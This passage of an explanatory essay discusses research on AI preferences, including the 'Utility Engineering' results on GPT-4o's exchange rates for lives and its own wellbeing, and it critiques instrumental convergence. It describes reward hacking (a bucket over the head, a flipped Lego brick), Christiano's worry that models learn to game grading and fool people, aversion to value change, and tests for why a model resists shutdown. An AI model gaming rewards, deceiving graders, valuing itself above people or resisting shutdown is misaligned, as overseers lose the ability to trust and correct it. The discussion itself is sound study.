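Here μ is the average value of an event to the model, σ is how much that value varies, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number. If x has an average value of 1, y has an average value of 0, and σ is 1 for both, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

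Consistent preferences don't go in circles. Omohundro's example of circular preferences is someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person could waste a fortune on travel without ever being satisfied. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models had circular preferences among less than 1% of sets of three events, compared with a quarter for a model that answered at random.

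The models also seemed to act on these preferences to some extent. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models gave their most preferred answer more than 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences look human. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's tend to. On this curve, money loses value quickly over the first few months of delay and then more slowly. If a dollar loses 9% of its value in the first month, it might still be worth about 14 cents after five years. If it lost 9% every month, as it might for an idealised agent, it would be worth about a third of a cent. GPT-4o has no lifespan or living expenses, so it probably picked up this pattern from people.

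Other preferences would surprise most people. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the same model might deny such preferences if asked directly.

These exchange rates are less reliable than they seem. To get them, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value of N lives is a × ln(N) + b, where a and b depend on the country. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much value as going from 1 to 10, so a modest preference can produce a large ratio. If a is 0.5 for both countries and the values of a single life differ by 1.15, ten lives in one country equal one in the other. But with σ at 1, a model choosing between one life in each country would pick the favoured one only about 79% of the time. The model also has to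 answer "A" or "B", so it cannot rate the lives as equal.

If intelligence led to a desire for power, we would expect more capable models to want power more. Mazeika and colleagues scored each event by how much power it would give an AI. The models moderately favoured power that involved no force, but the more capable ones did not favour it more strongly. Most of the more capable models were more strongly opposed to power that relied on force. This is evidence against the simplest version of instrumental convergence, but it is weak because developers train models to say that they oppose violence.

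The larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, a result that fits instrumental convergence better. An agent protecting its goals would answer like this, but so would almost anyone with strong preferences. Even without a plan for the future, a parent would hate the idea of no longer loving their child. Mazeika and colleagues add that these answers do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

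"Utility Engineering" also changed a model's preferences by training it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, even on questions that were not in the training. The result gives some support to LeCun's claim that a machine's objectives are easier to change than a person's.

### What comes from text and what comes from rewards

Larger models' preferences were more alike than those of smaller ones, and Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because the models learned from much of the same text. But most companies also train their models with rewards, by scoring the models' answers and adjusting the models to score better. The companies often want similar answers, so the similar preferences could come from either kind of training.

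Training on text gives a model a good understanding of what people want. Thorstad tested GPT-4o on Russell's example of a badly chosen goal. He told it to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o replied that it would not, and that its aim would be to save lives, not to cause unnecessary harm. Thorstad concludes that we can't assume an advanced AI would take its instructions as literally as Russell's imaginary machines do.

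But a model can understand what people want without wanting it, just as a successful fraudster understands honesty very well without being honest. A single conversation is also weak evidence of what a model would do if it could run the experiment.

Rewards can teach a model to get a high score in ways nobody intended. Thorstad describes a system that was rewarded for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the brick on end and let it fall.

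Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, raised a similar worry about much more capable models in November 2026. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His argument doesn't depend on a human survival instinct. A model whose only goal was a high score would be like the robot with the switch, and understanding people well would make it better at fooling them.

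Tarsney mentions the view that systems built on language models are easier to align than systems trained with rewards. The distinction was clearer when language models were trained mostly to predict text. As companies train these models more with rewards, their initial training on text becomes less reassuring.

Suppose a model tries to avoid a shutdown during a test. Researchers could find out more about why by changing the conditions:

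- If it is imitating human writing, it should resist more when the test resembles a story about a rebellious machine, and it may resist even when being switched off would help with its task.
- If it is protecting its task, it should stop resisting once it knows that another machine will finish the job.
- If it learned to resist from rewards, earlier versions of the same model should resist less, and the behaviour should grow during that part of the training.

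More than one explanation could be true of the same model. For example, it might get the idea of resisting from fiction and then learn from rewards that finishing the task matters more than anything else.
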